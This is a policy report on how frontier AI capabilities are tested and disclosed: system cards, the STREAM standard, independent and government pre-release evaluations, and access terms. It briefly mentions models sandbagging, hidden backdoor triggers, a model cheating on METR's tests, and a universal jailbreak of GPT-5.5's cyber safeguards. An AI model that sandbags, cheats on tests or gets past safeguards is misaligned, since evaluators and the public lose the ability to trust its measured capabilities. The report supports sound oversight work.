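System cards are often the only public source on a new model's dangerous capabilities, and developers decide what goes into them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes selective reporting that distorts the record in opposite directions. A company that reports only tests run with safeguards on makes its model look less dangerous than it could be if someone bypassed them. In general capability tests, companies have made their models look better by trying several versions to do well on a particular benchmark, or by comparing their own model with rivals' outdated scores. The same company may have reason to publish low scores for bioweapons and high scores for programming.

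A system card can also mislead through the choice of test. In OpenAI's report on o3, the model scored 59 percent, the same as the earlier o1, on a virology test that required it to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must pick out all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier format may have been saturated and hidden the improvement. OpenAI was not necessarily concealing it, since SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, but readers could not tell from the reported scores that o3 had improved on o1.

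Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is unequal because the experts took the harder version of the test. Even so, readers of the original report could see that Gemini had improved but not that it performed at about the level of specialists.

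STREAM is a reporting standard meant to make such problems visible. Its authors consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks and has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | What the developer should report | Mistake it helps readers avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test concerns, the results that would confirm it or rule it out, and a sample question | Treating a quiz on facts as a test of practical skill |
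| Test construction | Number and type of questions, scoring and quality checks | Overlooking a format that is too easy |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools | Taking a refusal for inability |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, uncertainty and number of runs | Taking noise for progress |
| Baseline | Human scores, or a reason for leaving them out | Not knowing whether a score is high |
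| Interpretation | Conclusions, what would disprove them, time allowed for review and any disagreements | Accepting a conclusion that no result could have changed |

Some of these details could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to show those to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement in the report. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could score well by perfectly describing a poor test.

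Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report met 16 in full or in part, and none met the other seven. No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a result that would have disproved its conclusions. On its best-documented test, the Gemini report met five of 19 applicable criteria in full or in part, and the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. Companies could therefore improve their reports a good deal by copying one another. These were among the most detailed reports at the time, so the average report was probably worse.

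Broader measures of openness have fallen since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74 percent the year before, but that Writer and IBM raised their scores considerably. Some new laws require certain disclosures, which may slow or reverse the decline.

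Even a long system card can leave out the claim that matters most to a reader. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page card for GPT-5.6 Sol does not mention the model's part in training the smaller model. Outsiders who wanted to check OpenAI's claim about the weeks saved would have to start from an advertisement.

### How far outsiders underestimate

The best-measured source of the underestimate is the age of the evidence. Academic papers typically test models already three to 10 months behind the frontier at the time of testing, depending on which dates one trusts, and readers see the results later still. Forecasts give direct evidence of what observers believe. FRI's experts predicted a top LiveCodeBench Pro score less than half of what GPT-5.2 achieved, and even the AI Digest group's forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low.

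The claim that old papers lead people to underestimate current AI is only an inference. Gringras and Salahshoor measured what the papers contain, and nobody in these studies asked doctors or officials what they concluded from them. People who regularly use a recent model may pay little attention to a paper about an old one. Beliefs about unreleased models are even harder to check, because outsiders don't have the models' scores for comparison.

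Overestimates are clearest where a model has to be useful outside a scored test. Forecasters expected far more novices to succeed in the laboratory, with or without AI, than actually did, and agents that could do all the engineering for a research project produced papers that experts rejected. But there are exceptions in both directions. The AI Digest group was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, an ordinary benchmark, and its forecast for revenue, which depends on people finding the products useful, was barely half the real figure.

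Adding 10 index points to every published finding would therefore be a poor correction. It might bring an old programming score closer to what current models can do, but it would be little help in predicting whether a novice with a current model could finish the laboratory tasks, which would take another trial to find out.

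## Pre-release testing by independent evaluators

An outside organisation that tests a model before its release can narrow the gap between measured and actual frontier capabilities in two ways. It tests a newer model than the public can use, one closer in capability to the developer's best. It may also get a version without safeguards, or see the model's raw reasoning, which helps it measure more of what the model can do. The developer decides whether to allow any of this, and often what the organisation may publish afterwards.

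Pre-release testing by independent evaluators is only a few years old. OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR called its early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude informal pilots or research collaborations. It did not want people to think it had audited either model, because it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had not provided meaningful oversight.

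According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an outside evaluator may check the developer's own tests, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks, such as experience with dangerous pathogens. Rerunning the developer's tests can expose coding errors or scores that shift with small changes to the prompt. But an evaluator using its own methods is more likely to find a capability that the developer never thought to test. Such work takes a lot of time, and the Forum notes that few people have both skill in elicitation and deep knowledge of a field like biology.

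### One engagement, step by step

Outside evaluators tested GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) later described the access they received and reprinted excerpts from its contracts with testers. The excerpts are illustrative, so any one tester's terms may differ.

An engagement starts with an agreement about secrecy and the scope of the tests. For GPT-5, the scope included long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 2026 guide for evaluators who work with a developer's internal systems, recommends that an agreement also settle access rights, conflicts of interest and legal protection for the evaluators. The guide also warns that evaluators may struggle to predict every form of access they will need. If the contract defines access too narrowly, they may be unable to follow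 up a surprising result.

The developer then chooses which checkpoint to share. OpenAI gave its GPT-5 testers early checkpoints. An early checkpoint lets testers begin sooner, but further training may make the released model stronger than the one they measured. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. Testing the final checkpoint avoids this error but leaves less time before release. A tester can compromise by running most tests on an early checkpoint and repeating a few on the final one, if the developer leaves time.

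OpenAI gives testers a model intended for the public by default, and deeper access when it considers this necessary. GPT-5's cybersecurity and biology testers had versions with and without safeguards, and several other organisations could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also shared some of its own results to show where it had seen improvements. A tester who gets only the default version faces the problem that lowered Fable 5's public scores.

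The testing window sets how often the testers can find a fault and try again. Let W be the number of working days, s the days needed for setting up and writing the report, and r the days needed to run the tests, read the transcripts and fix any problems. The testers can complete about

(W − s)/r

rounds. If s is two days and r is three, a five-day window allows one round and a 20-day window allows six. With only one round, a bug in the harness goes into the results or the testers have to discard the affected tasks. Extra computing power may not help much, because the testers need the results of one round to plan the next.

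Testers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model or their own mistakes, and seeing the developer's internal results would help. Charnock and colleagues report in their paper on evaluators' access that, in one 2025 evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Such a statement can help a tester catch a large error, but it does not show how far apart the two results were, and the tester has to trust the developer's comparison.

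Finally, the developer reviews what the tester wants to publish. OpenAI checks these reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One contract excerpt lets an evaluator use its results for research only if the use is non-commercial, discloses nothing confidential and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. On a plain reading, results from early checkpoints and helpful-only versions, which are often what testers most need to measure capability, stay confidential even after the finished model is released.

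Another excerpt is less strict. It exempts academic results obtained from the publicly released version, and its confidentiality duty ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI has approved several detailed reports, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on the older model o1. But when no report appears, readers cannot easily tell whether OpenAI refused to approve one or no test took place. One excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, which could stop the evaluator from explaining why it has not published a report.

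The published report may be a summary in the system card, a longer paper by the evaluator, or both. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators explain why they developed a test and the contexts to which its results apply. For a pre-release test, this should include which checkpoint was tested and how long the evaluator had access, because readers need both to judge whether a low score is likely to understate the model's capabilities.

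### How long testers get

Apollo Research and UK AISI had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. METR's test of OpenAI's o3 in 2025 was also short. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

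Evaluators with up to three weeks of access can find obvious problems using public benchmarks and existing prompting methods. They usually lack the time to design new tests, build a harness for the model or repeat failed runs. A short window therefore tends to lower M, although it can also leave a mistakenly high score uncorrected.

There is less evidence about exactly how long testers had in 2026, but release dates set an upper limit. Claude Mythos Preview went to partners six weeks (30 weekdays) after staff first used it, so a test lasting 20 weekdays would have had to begin within the first two weeks to finish before that release. Testers who wanted the final version would have had even less time if Anthropic was still training the model during those weeks.

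A longer test harms everyone outside the developer if it delays the release. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a four-week delay would put the public about 1.2 points further behind. That is small compared with the errors a rushed test can produce, and a developer can avoid some of the delay by letting outside evaluators work alongside its own testers. The delay would do more harm if capabilities were growing faster, or if the model could help defenders repair their software.

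### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things that evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, each including everything in the one before it.

| Level | What the tester gets | What this can reveal | Main costs to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | The model's outputs and raw reasoning; checkpoints and a helpful-only version; the option to switch off filters; basic information about training, safeguards and internal tests; at least 20 business days | Obvious dangerous capabilities, and whether a failure was a refusal | Possible misuse of an unrestricted model; staff time to set up and supervise access |
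| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; control over how the model chooses words; the probabilities behind its answers; filter responses; detailed internal test methods | Capabilities that prompts miss, smaller differences in scores, and weak points in filters | Clues to the model's size and design; leaked training data or ways past safeguards; more supervision |
| AL3 (white-box) | Internal activity; freedom to change the goal of fine-tuning; full access to filters; a detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal reports; more than 20 business days | Hidden behaviour that may not appear in outputs, including possible sandbagging | Greater risk that someone reconstructs parts of the model; exposure of trade secrets; the longest supervision |

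AL1 already provides more access than some testers have had. For example, testers who had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 got less time than AL1 provides, however good their access was otherwise.

AL2 improves capability tests mainly by allowing fine-tuning, which recovered hidden skills in the experiments described earlier when prompting did not. Testers can also see the probabilities behind the model's answers, which makes some scores more precise. Suppose a model has an even chance of being right on each of 100 multiple-choice questions. By the formula given earlier, a tester who sees one answer to each question gets a score with a sampling error of five percentage points. Averaging the probabilities the model assigns to the correct answers removes this error without repeated runs, though the score still depends on which questions the test contains. The method works less well when a model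 reasons at length before answering, because the final probabilities then depend on the particular reasoning it produced.

The case for AL3 is less certain. White-box methods have found harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging in open-weight models, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a closed model. The auditing team's failure in the sandbagging experiment described earlier is another reason for caution. A developer deciding how to use its staff's time would probably gain more by moving a tester from one week at AL1 to four weeks at AL2 than by offering one week at AL3.

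More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, seeing the model's output probabilities helps a tester who has little time, because it reduces the number of runs needed. But internal reports may be of little use in a short testing window, because testers don't have time to read them. And information about the training data can't fully replace access to the model's internals when a tester is looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

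An evaluator with a helpful-only model could misuse it, and someone with enough grey-box access might work out details of the model's design. Developers can reduce these security risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, logging every action and closing accounts automatically when the test ends. One staff member can coordinate the work, so that evaluators don't have to take every problem to a different team. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers, but they do not estimate how many staff hours it would take. Their judgement is plausible, since companies have offered most of AL2's elements before.

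### What outside tests have changed

The clearest example of outside influence is the review of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. Anyone could fine-tune the model after release, so OpenAI fine-tuned it first to estimate the worst a malicious user might do with it. Few outsiders have the equipment for such experiments, and OpenAI asked outside evaluators to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. The review took several weeks. In response, OpenAI changed its final fine-tuning process. It also published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected others.

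This review changed how OpenAI estimated the model's capability, though OpenAI does not say in its account whether the estimate went up or down. It also suggests that evaluators without a frontier company's computing budget can improve a test if they examine it early enough. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers method reviews most useful while the developer can still change the design. But a review cannot replace running the test, because some faults appear only when the software runs.

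Outside testing has also affected safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the British and US government institutes examine versions of their filters, along with known weaknesses, so that testers could find more.

Evidence that independent tests have changed a release is weaker. OpenAI says such tests have helped shape its decisions, and gives ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as examples. For these models, it asked a panel of biology experts to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only version and judge how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert. OpenAI included their answers in its assessment and released both models. Its account doesn't mention any release that was stopped or delayed because of an outside result. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the reported reason came from its own tests.

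An evaluation can also leave the main question unanswered. METR's three incompatible estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol neither confirmed nor ruled out a large advance. SecureBio's harder virology test showed an improvement in o3 that OpenAI's reported score had not, but that result came after o3's release.

These examples probably understate evaluators' influence. A developer that fixes a model after a private warning may never announce the fix, and the evaluator may not be free to disclose it. But outsiders cannot credit evaluators for undisclosed changes, and a developer can claim that testing shaped a decision without explaining what it would have decided otherwise.

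### Access, money and shared assumptions

Most of this testing depends on the developer's consent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's framework at only 25 percent for having outsiders replicate its evaluations. The developer had promised outside tests of its safeguards only if it judged them warranted and could find good testers. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that use non-public information. An evaluator who wants access to the next model therefore has a reason to soften criticism of the current one.

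*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who test models without permission may lose their access or face legal threats. Some experts therefore want a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who test in good faith.

Evaluators do publish unwelcome findings, which is the best reply to the worry about goodwill. With OpenAI's approval, METR published its findings on Sol's cheating. This is good evidence that developers permit more than praise. It is weaker evidence about how approval affects reports in general, because outsiders cannot count the passages that evaluators removed or never wrote.

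METR occasionally tests models after their release without involving the developer, which provides a partial check on whether contracts with developers bias its results. If an evaluator's independent results were regularly higher or more critical than its results under contract, readers would have reason to suspect bias. They would need to allow for differences between the versions tested, because the pre-release version may have had fewer filters.

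Payment can also make assessors dependent on developers. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the result. Such a condition removes the direct reward for a favourable finding, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. Some assessors decline payment, and METR takes no compensation for its evaluations with developers. Assessors that decline have to raise money elsewhere, and if they have only a few donors, they depend on those donors instead.

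In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose paying evaluators from a common fund to separate the people who pay from the people who evaluate. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* uses the TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began by inspecting steam boilers, as a model and calls for trusted institutions to be in place before a first AI disaster. A common fund would weaken the link between a developer and its evaluator, but it would also give whoever runs the fund considerable power over which risks receive attention.

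Evaluators can also be too similar to the developers whose models they test. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified people that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Members of both groups often know one another and think about AI risk in similar ways, so their agreement is less informative even if they are honest.

The size of that effect depends on how far their errors go together. Suppose a developer and an evaluator each measure a capability, and each result has an error with standard deviation σ. If the correlation between the errors is ρ, their average has an error of

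σ√((1 + ρ)/2)

If two evaluations each have a standard deviation of error of 10 points and their errors are independent, averaging them reduces the error to 7.1 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 9.5. An evaluator who uses the developer's harness may get a better score from the model, as ARC Prize's results suggest, but will also share any faults in the harness. Running at least some tasks with both the developer's setup and the evaluator's own would show how much the result depends on the choice of setup.

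### When testing starts too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that safety policies rely too much on pre-release testing. Such testing suits products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but a powerful AI model can cause harm before its release. Thieves might steal its weights, an employee might misuse it, or the model might pursue goals that its developers did not intend. If staff start using the model before testing begins, the tests come too late to prevent harm in the meantime.

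The argument also applies to what outsiders know about capabilities, since a test timed for release would never cover an exploratory model like Anthropic's Model 2. METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, to forecast what their next models will be able to do, and to disclose how they handle dangerous capabilities in non-public models too. It still considers pre-deployment testing necessary. METR carries out such tests itself, so it had little to gain from pointing out their limits.

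If outsiders had needed 20 business days with Mythos Preview before staff could use it widely, Anthropic would have had to give them a checkpoint from about four weeks earlier or delay internal use. The earlier checkpoint might have been weaker, and the delay would have slowed Anthropic's research. A short test before internal use, followed by a longer one before release, would limit both problems. From the first test, outsiders could at least learn that a much stronger model existed, even if the scores were rough.

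Results that arrive after release can still correct a published score, guide customers and help the developer prepare for its next model. They are much less useful for deciding whether to release the current model, particularly if the developer is publishing the weights and cannot take them back.

### Three proposals for better testing

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside tests. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluators. METR staff contributed to the standard, which covers independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Charnock and colleagues quote its recommendation that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the property they are testing. The standard also recommends giving them, where relevant, the system prompt (the developer's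 standing instructions to the model), information about training, earlier internal results and known weaknesses.

The Frontier Model Forum represents developers, and its guidance leaves them more discretion. Developers decide when and how deeply to involve outside evaluators, and should give them only the information they need. The guidance describes what member companies do or have considered, and does not set a standard. The Forum also asks evaluators for clear methods, complete reporting and good security.

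Brundage and colleagues propose a broader practice called frontier AI auditing. An auditor would use non-public information to check a company's safety and security claims, and would look at internal deployment as well as products. That would answer part of METR's objection. The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how much confidence an audit supports. They are separate from AL1 to AL3, which describe what a tester receives. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information and less trust in what the company says. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to reach AAL-3 or AAL-4 in practice.

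The proposals differ most when a developer and an evaluator disagree. Suppose the evaluator wants to fine-tune a model and the developer refuses. If users can fine-tune the model themselves, the evaluator could cite AEF-1, which recommends fine-tuning access in that case. Under the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, the developer could reply that the test did not need fine-tuning access. An auditor under Brundage and colleagues' scheme could continue with less access, but would have to report a lower level of assurance. Kalkar and colleagues would let an independent arbitrator decide. If the evidence remained unavailable, the evaluator could publish a finding of insufficient evidence, so refusing access would no longer protect a company from an unfavourable result.

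The proposals would also change how companies and evaluators resolve disagreements over publication. The current OpenAI excerpts require written approval to publish. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and would allow a shortened public report while the company's board received the full one. Kalkar and colleagues would send technical disputes to a separate panel and keep unresolved ones visible in the record. These rules would reduce M − P more than a longer testing window would, since extra time mainly improves M.

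The auditing scheme would also cost the most. It needs many more qualified auditors, and rapid growth could reduce audits to routine checklists. Brundage and colleagues want a body to supervise the auditors, like the one for auditors of US public companies. They also want audit conclusions to expire once the system has changed too much for the conclusions to remain valid. Brundage, the lead author, has an interest in the idea's success. He explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that he co-founded AVERI, a non-profit research institute that works to make such audits universal.

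None of the three documents can force a developer to open its model to outsiders. Brundage and colleagues therefore want customers to help pressure developers, starting with governments that buy AI for health care or defence. They also want governments to decide which AI risks insurance must cover, so that insurers have more reason to ask for an audit. A company that sells mainly to such buyers would lose business by refusing, but a company that kept its best model for its own research would not lose sales by refusing to have that model audited.

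## Government testing before release

A government can ask to test even a model that a company keeps for its own research, and it has classified knowledge and secure facilities that private evaluators lack. But in 2026 the US and British government institutes still needed the developer's consent to test a model, and they did not always publish what they found. Government testing can therefore leave officials much better informed about a new model than the public is.

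### What a government can add

A private evaluator testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon needs correct answers to score it against, and for the most dangerous steps those may be secret. Government testers can check the model's answers against classified information. They may have a similar advantage in cybersecurity, where a private tester might have to buy unpublished software flaws that an intelligence agency already knows about.

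Sending classified questions to a developer's ordinary servers would expose them to the company's staff. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI's newer agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments. Classified questions are unlikely to enter a model's training data, so a high score is less likely to come from memorised answers.

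Under the same agreements, developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These models serve the same purpose as the helpful-only models that some private evaluators receive.

Under a voluntary agreement, though, the developer can decline a test, offer an early checkpoint or allow too few days for testing. The institute has no legal right to insist on more, and giving it one would take a law.

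### American agreements and evaluations

In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, which covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that these provide for "pre-deployment evaluations and other research". CAISI may also test the models after release.

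By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The count doesn't show how thorough they were, because an evaluation could be anything from a few days of automated questions to months of expert work. If all 40 came after the first agreements, CAISI averaged about two a month. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. At that rate, even if it spent everything on evaluations, it could afford only about $400,000 for each. Epoch AI spent about half that on GPT-6 Astra's attempts at 68 mathematics problems. Developers can let CAISI run their models for free, but it would still have to pay the specialists who write the tasks and read the transcripts.

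Reading the transcripts matters because a correct final answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers who had Claude Opus 4.8 write conference papers, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the outcome, so an agent that books the right flight passes even if it made a serious mistake along the way.

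CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also been CAISI's acting director. Staff can run tests without a permanent director, but an acting director who also runs NIST has less time to negotiate access with companies or to argue for publishing an unwelcome result.

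### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route to government testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities, and a model that meets a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials then ask participating developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", the companies that get early access.

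The full 30 days would include at least 20 weekdays, enough to meet the guideline in the EU's code of practice and far more than the week or less that some testers have had. The window also falls before even selected customers get the model, so the results could still affect that first release.

However, the procedure covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually helpful with dangerous biology but mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold. The 30 days are also counted back from a release, so it is unclear when, if ever, officials would ask to see a model with no release date, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

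Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a company to train a model to score just below it. But few people can then look for mistakes in the benchmark, and even FrontierMath turned out to contain many. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on either decision.

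The Federation's remedy is for the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. But the NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so the assessors would be less clearly independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the developers. The Federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already work under contract. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Without them, a bank that does not get early access cannot tell whether it failed a requirement or was never considered.

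In early August the White House completed a voluntary framework for the tests that the order had called for. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as assessments of a model's offensive cyber skills before its wider release, which the government invites developers to join. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that month that the White House had not released the framework, and it was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check what the framework requires of developers or what happens after a worrying result.

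### Less publication and more self-policing

CAISI used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. It stopped in 2026, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press. By November 8 it had not resumed publishing them. Meanwhile, OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

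On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, and that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. The accord could improve what outsiders know if the auditors get good access, but it does not require companies to give government testers access.

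Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, told the Associated Press that it is unclear what role government testing plays if companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire evaluators. One role is to run tests that need classified information. Another is to check the evaluations that companies run or commission, since a company can limit a private evaluator's access or end its contract. But CAISI also depends on the companies' consent, so it can check these evaluations only as far as the companies allow.

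Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force within a week of the accord, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force began work in October with a 120-day deadline, which would fall in February 2027, and told AI companies to report incidents. Such reports can reveal a capability that the tests missed, such as an agent's ability to break into another company's systems. But officials receive them only after the harm has occurred, and a model that has caused no incident may still be very capable.

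CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. However, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on November 8, citing two anonymous former officials, that its officials have recently had to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

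There is no known case of an altered finding. But if someone did soften a result, outsiders would be unlikely to notice, because there is no published report to compare with other tests. Publication would therefore protect the centre's credibility whichever office it reports to.

### What UK AISI found

UK AISI has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's, according to Associated Press figures. It measures cyber capability partly with single hacking tasks. A simulated attack on a whole network, by contrast, requires the model to find its own way from one step to the next, remember what it has learned and recover from its mistakes.

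One of these simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview finished it in three of 10 attempts. In May a newer checkpoint finished it in six of 10. METR's suite has very few tasks this long, so even one such simulation adds useful evidence about what models can do on long tasks.

Small changes in reliability have a large effect on a test like this. If a model completes each of n steps with probability q, independently of the others, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of finishing is

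q^n

With 32 steps, a 30 percent chance of finishing corresponds to a success rate per step, q, of about 96.3 percent, and a 60 percent chance corresponds to about 98.4 percent. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7 to 1.6 percent therefore doubles the number of completed attacks. In the real simulation, a model can often retry a failed step, and some steps are harder than others, but a modest gain in skill can still look like a sudden jump in results.

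The number of attempts is also small. The exact 95 percent confidence interval is 7 to 65 percent for the first result and 26 to 88 percent for the second. If the two checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell at random across their 20 attempts, the newer one would get six or more about 18 percent of the time. The results therefore establish that Mythos Preview could carry out the whole attack, but they are only weak evidence that it improved between April and May. Comparing how many steps the failed attempts completed would show more clearly whether it did.

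The first finding matters more to someone defending a network. A model that succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, if the attempts are independent. Alert defenders would lower that figure.

UK AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 around the time of its release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute found it the most capable model in the world on single cyber tasks, and that it could also complete the 32-step attack. Overall, it seemed about as good as Mythos Preview at carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly worse. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, which showed the model's capabilities more fully than the public version would have.

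Outsiders could not run Mythos Preview, but they learned from UK AISI's published results that it had completed an attack that would take an expert 20 hours. Publishing the results gave the public a more accurate view of the model's capabilities without letting more people use it for an attack.

### Transformer's criticism

OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous cyber requests. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past those safeguards, in six hours of work. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its outside testers confirmed the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. UK AISI could not properly run the tests needed to check this.

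Transformer argues that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It welcomes companies' willingness to let government institutes test at all, but considers such tests of limited use if the testers cannot check the final version and the company has no duty to act on their findings. It concedes that the improved safeguards may work, and that OpenAI can also monitor requests and ban accounts.

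The criticism applies mainly to the release decision. UK AISI had measured what GPT-5.5 could do, and a later change to the filters did not make that measurement wrong. But it was still uncertain how much of the model's capability an ordinary user could reach. Executive Order 14409, issued after the article, addresses only part of the objection. It could give US testers more time, but participation is still voluntary.

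### The dispute over British access

UK AISI's access became less secure in September 2026. Anthropic did not let the institute review Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had released to vetted users on September 1. On September 25, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

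This happened because the White House had asked the largest American developers to stop sharing new models with UK AISI before release. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports the administration's explanation that the United States should check the systems first because the developers are American companies. Trump had also complained that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. The companies did not object to the request, according to a Politico report that Kommersant cites.

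It is less clear whether the request explains the first refusal. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the request led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1, but Kommersant dates the request to late September, several weeks after that model's release. Anthropic may have first refused for its own reasons, the White House may have made the request privately earlier, or British testers may have lost access only after the release.

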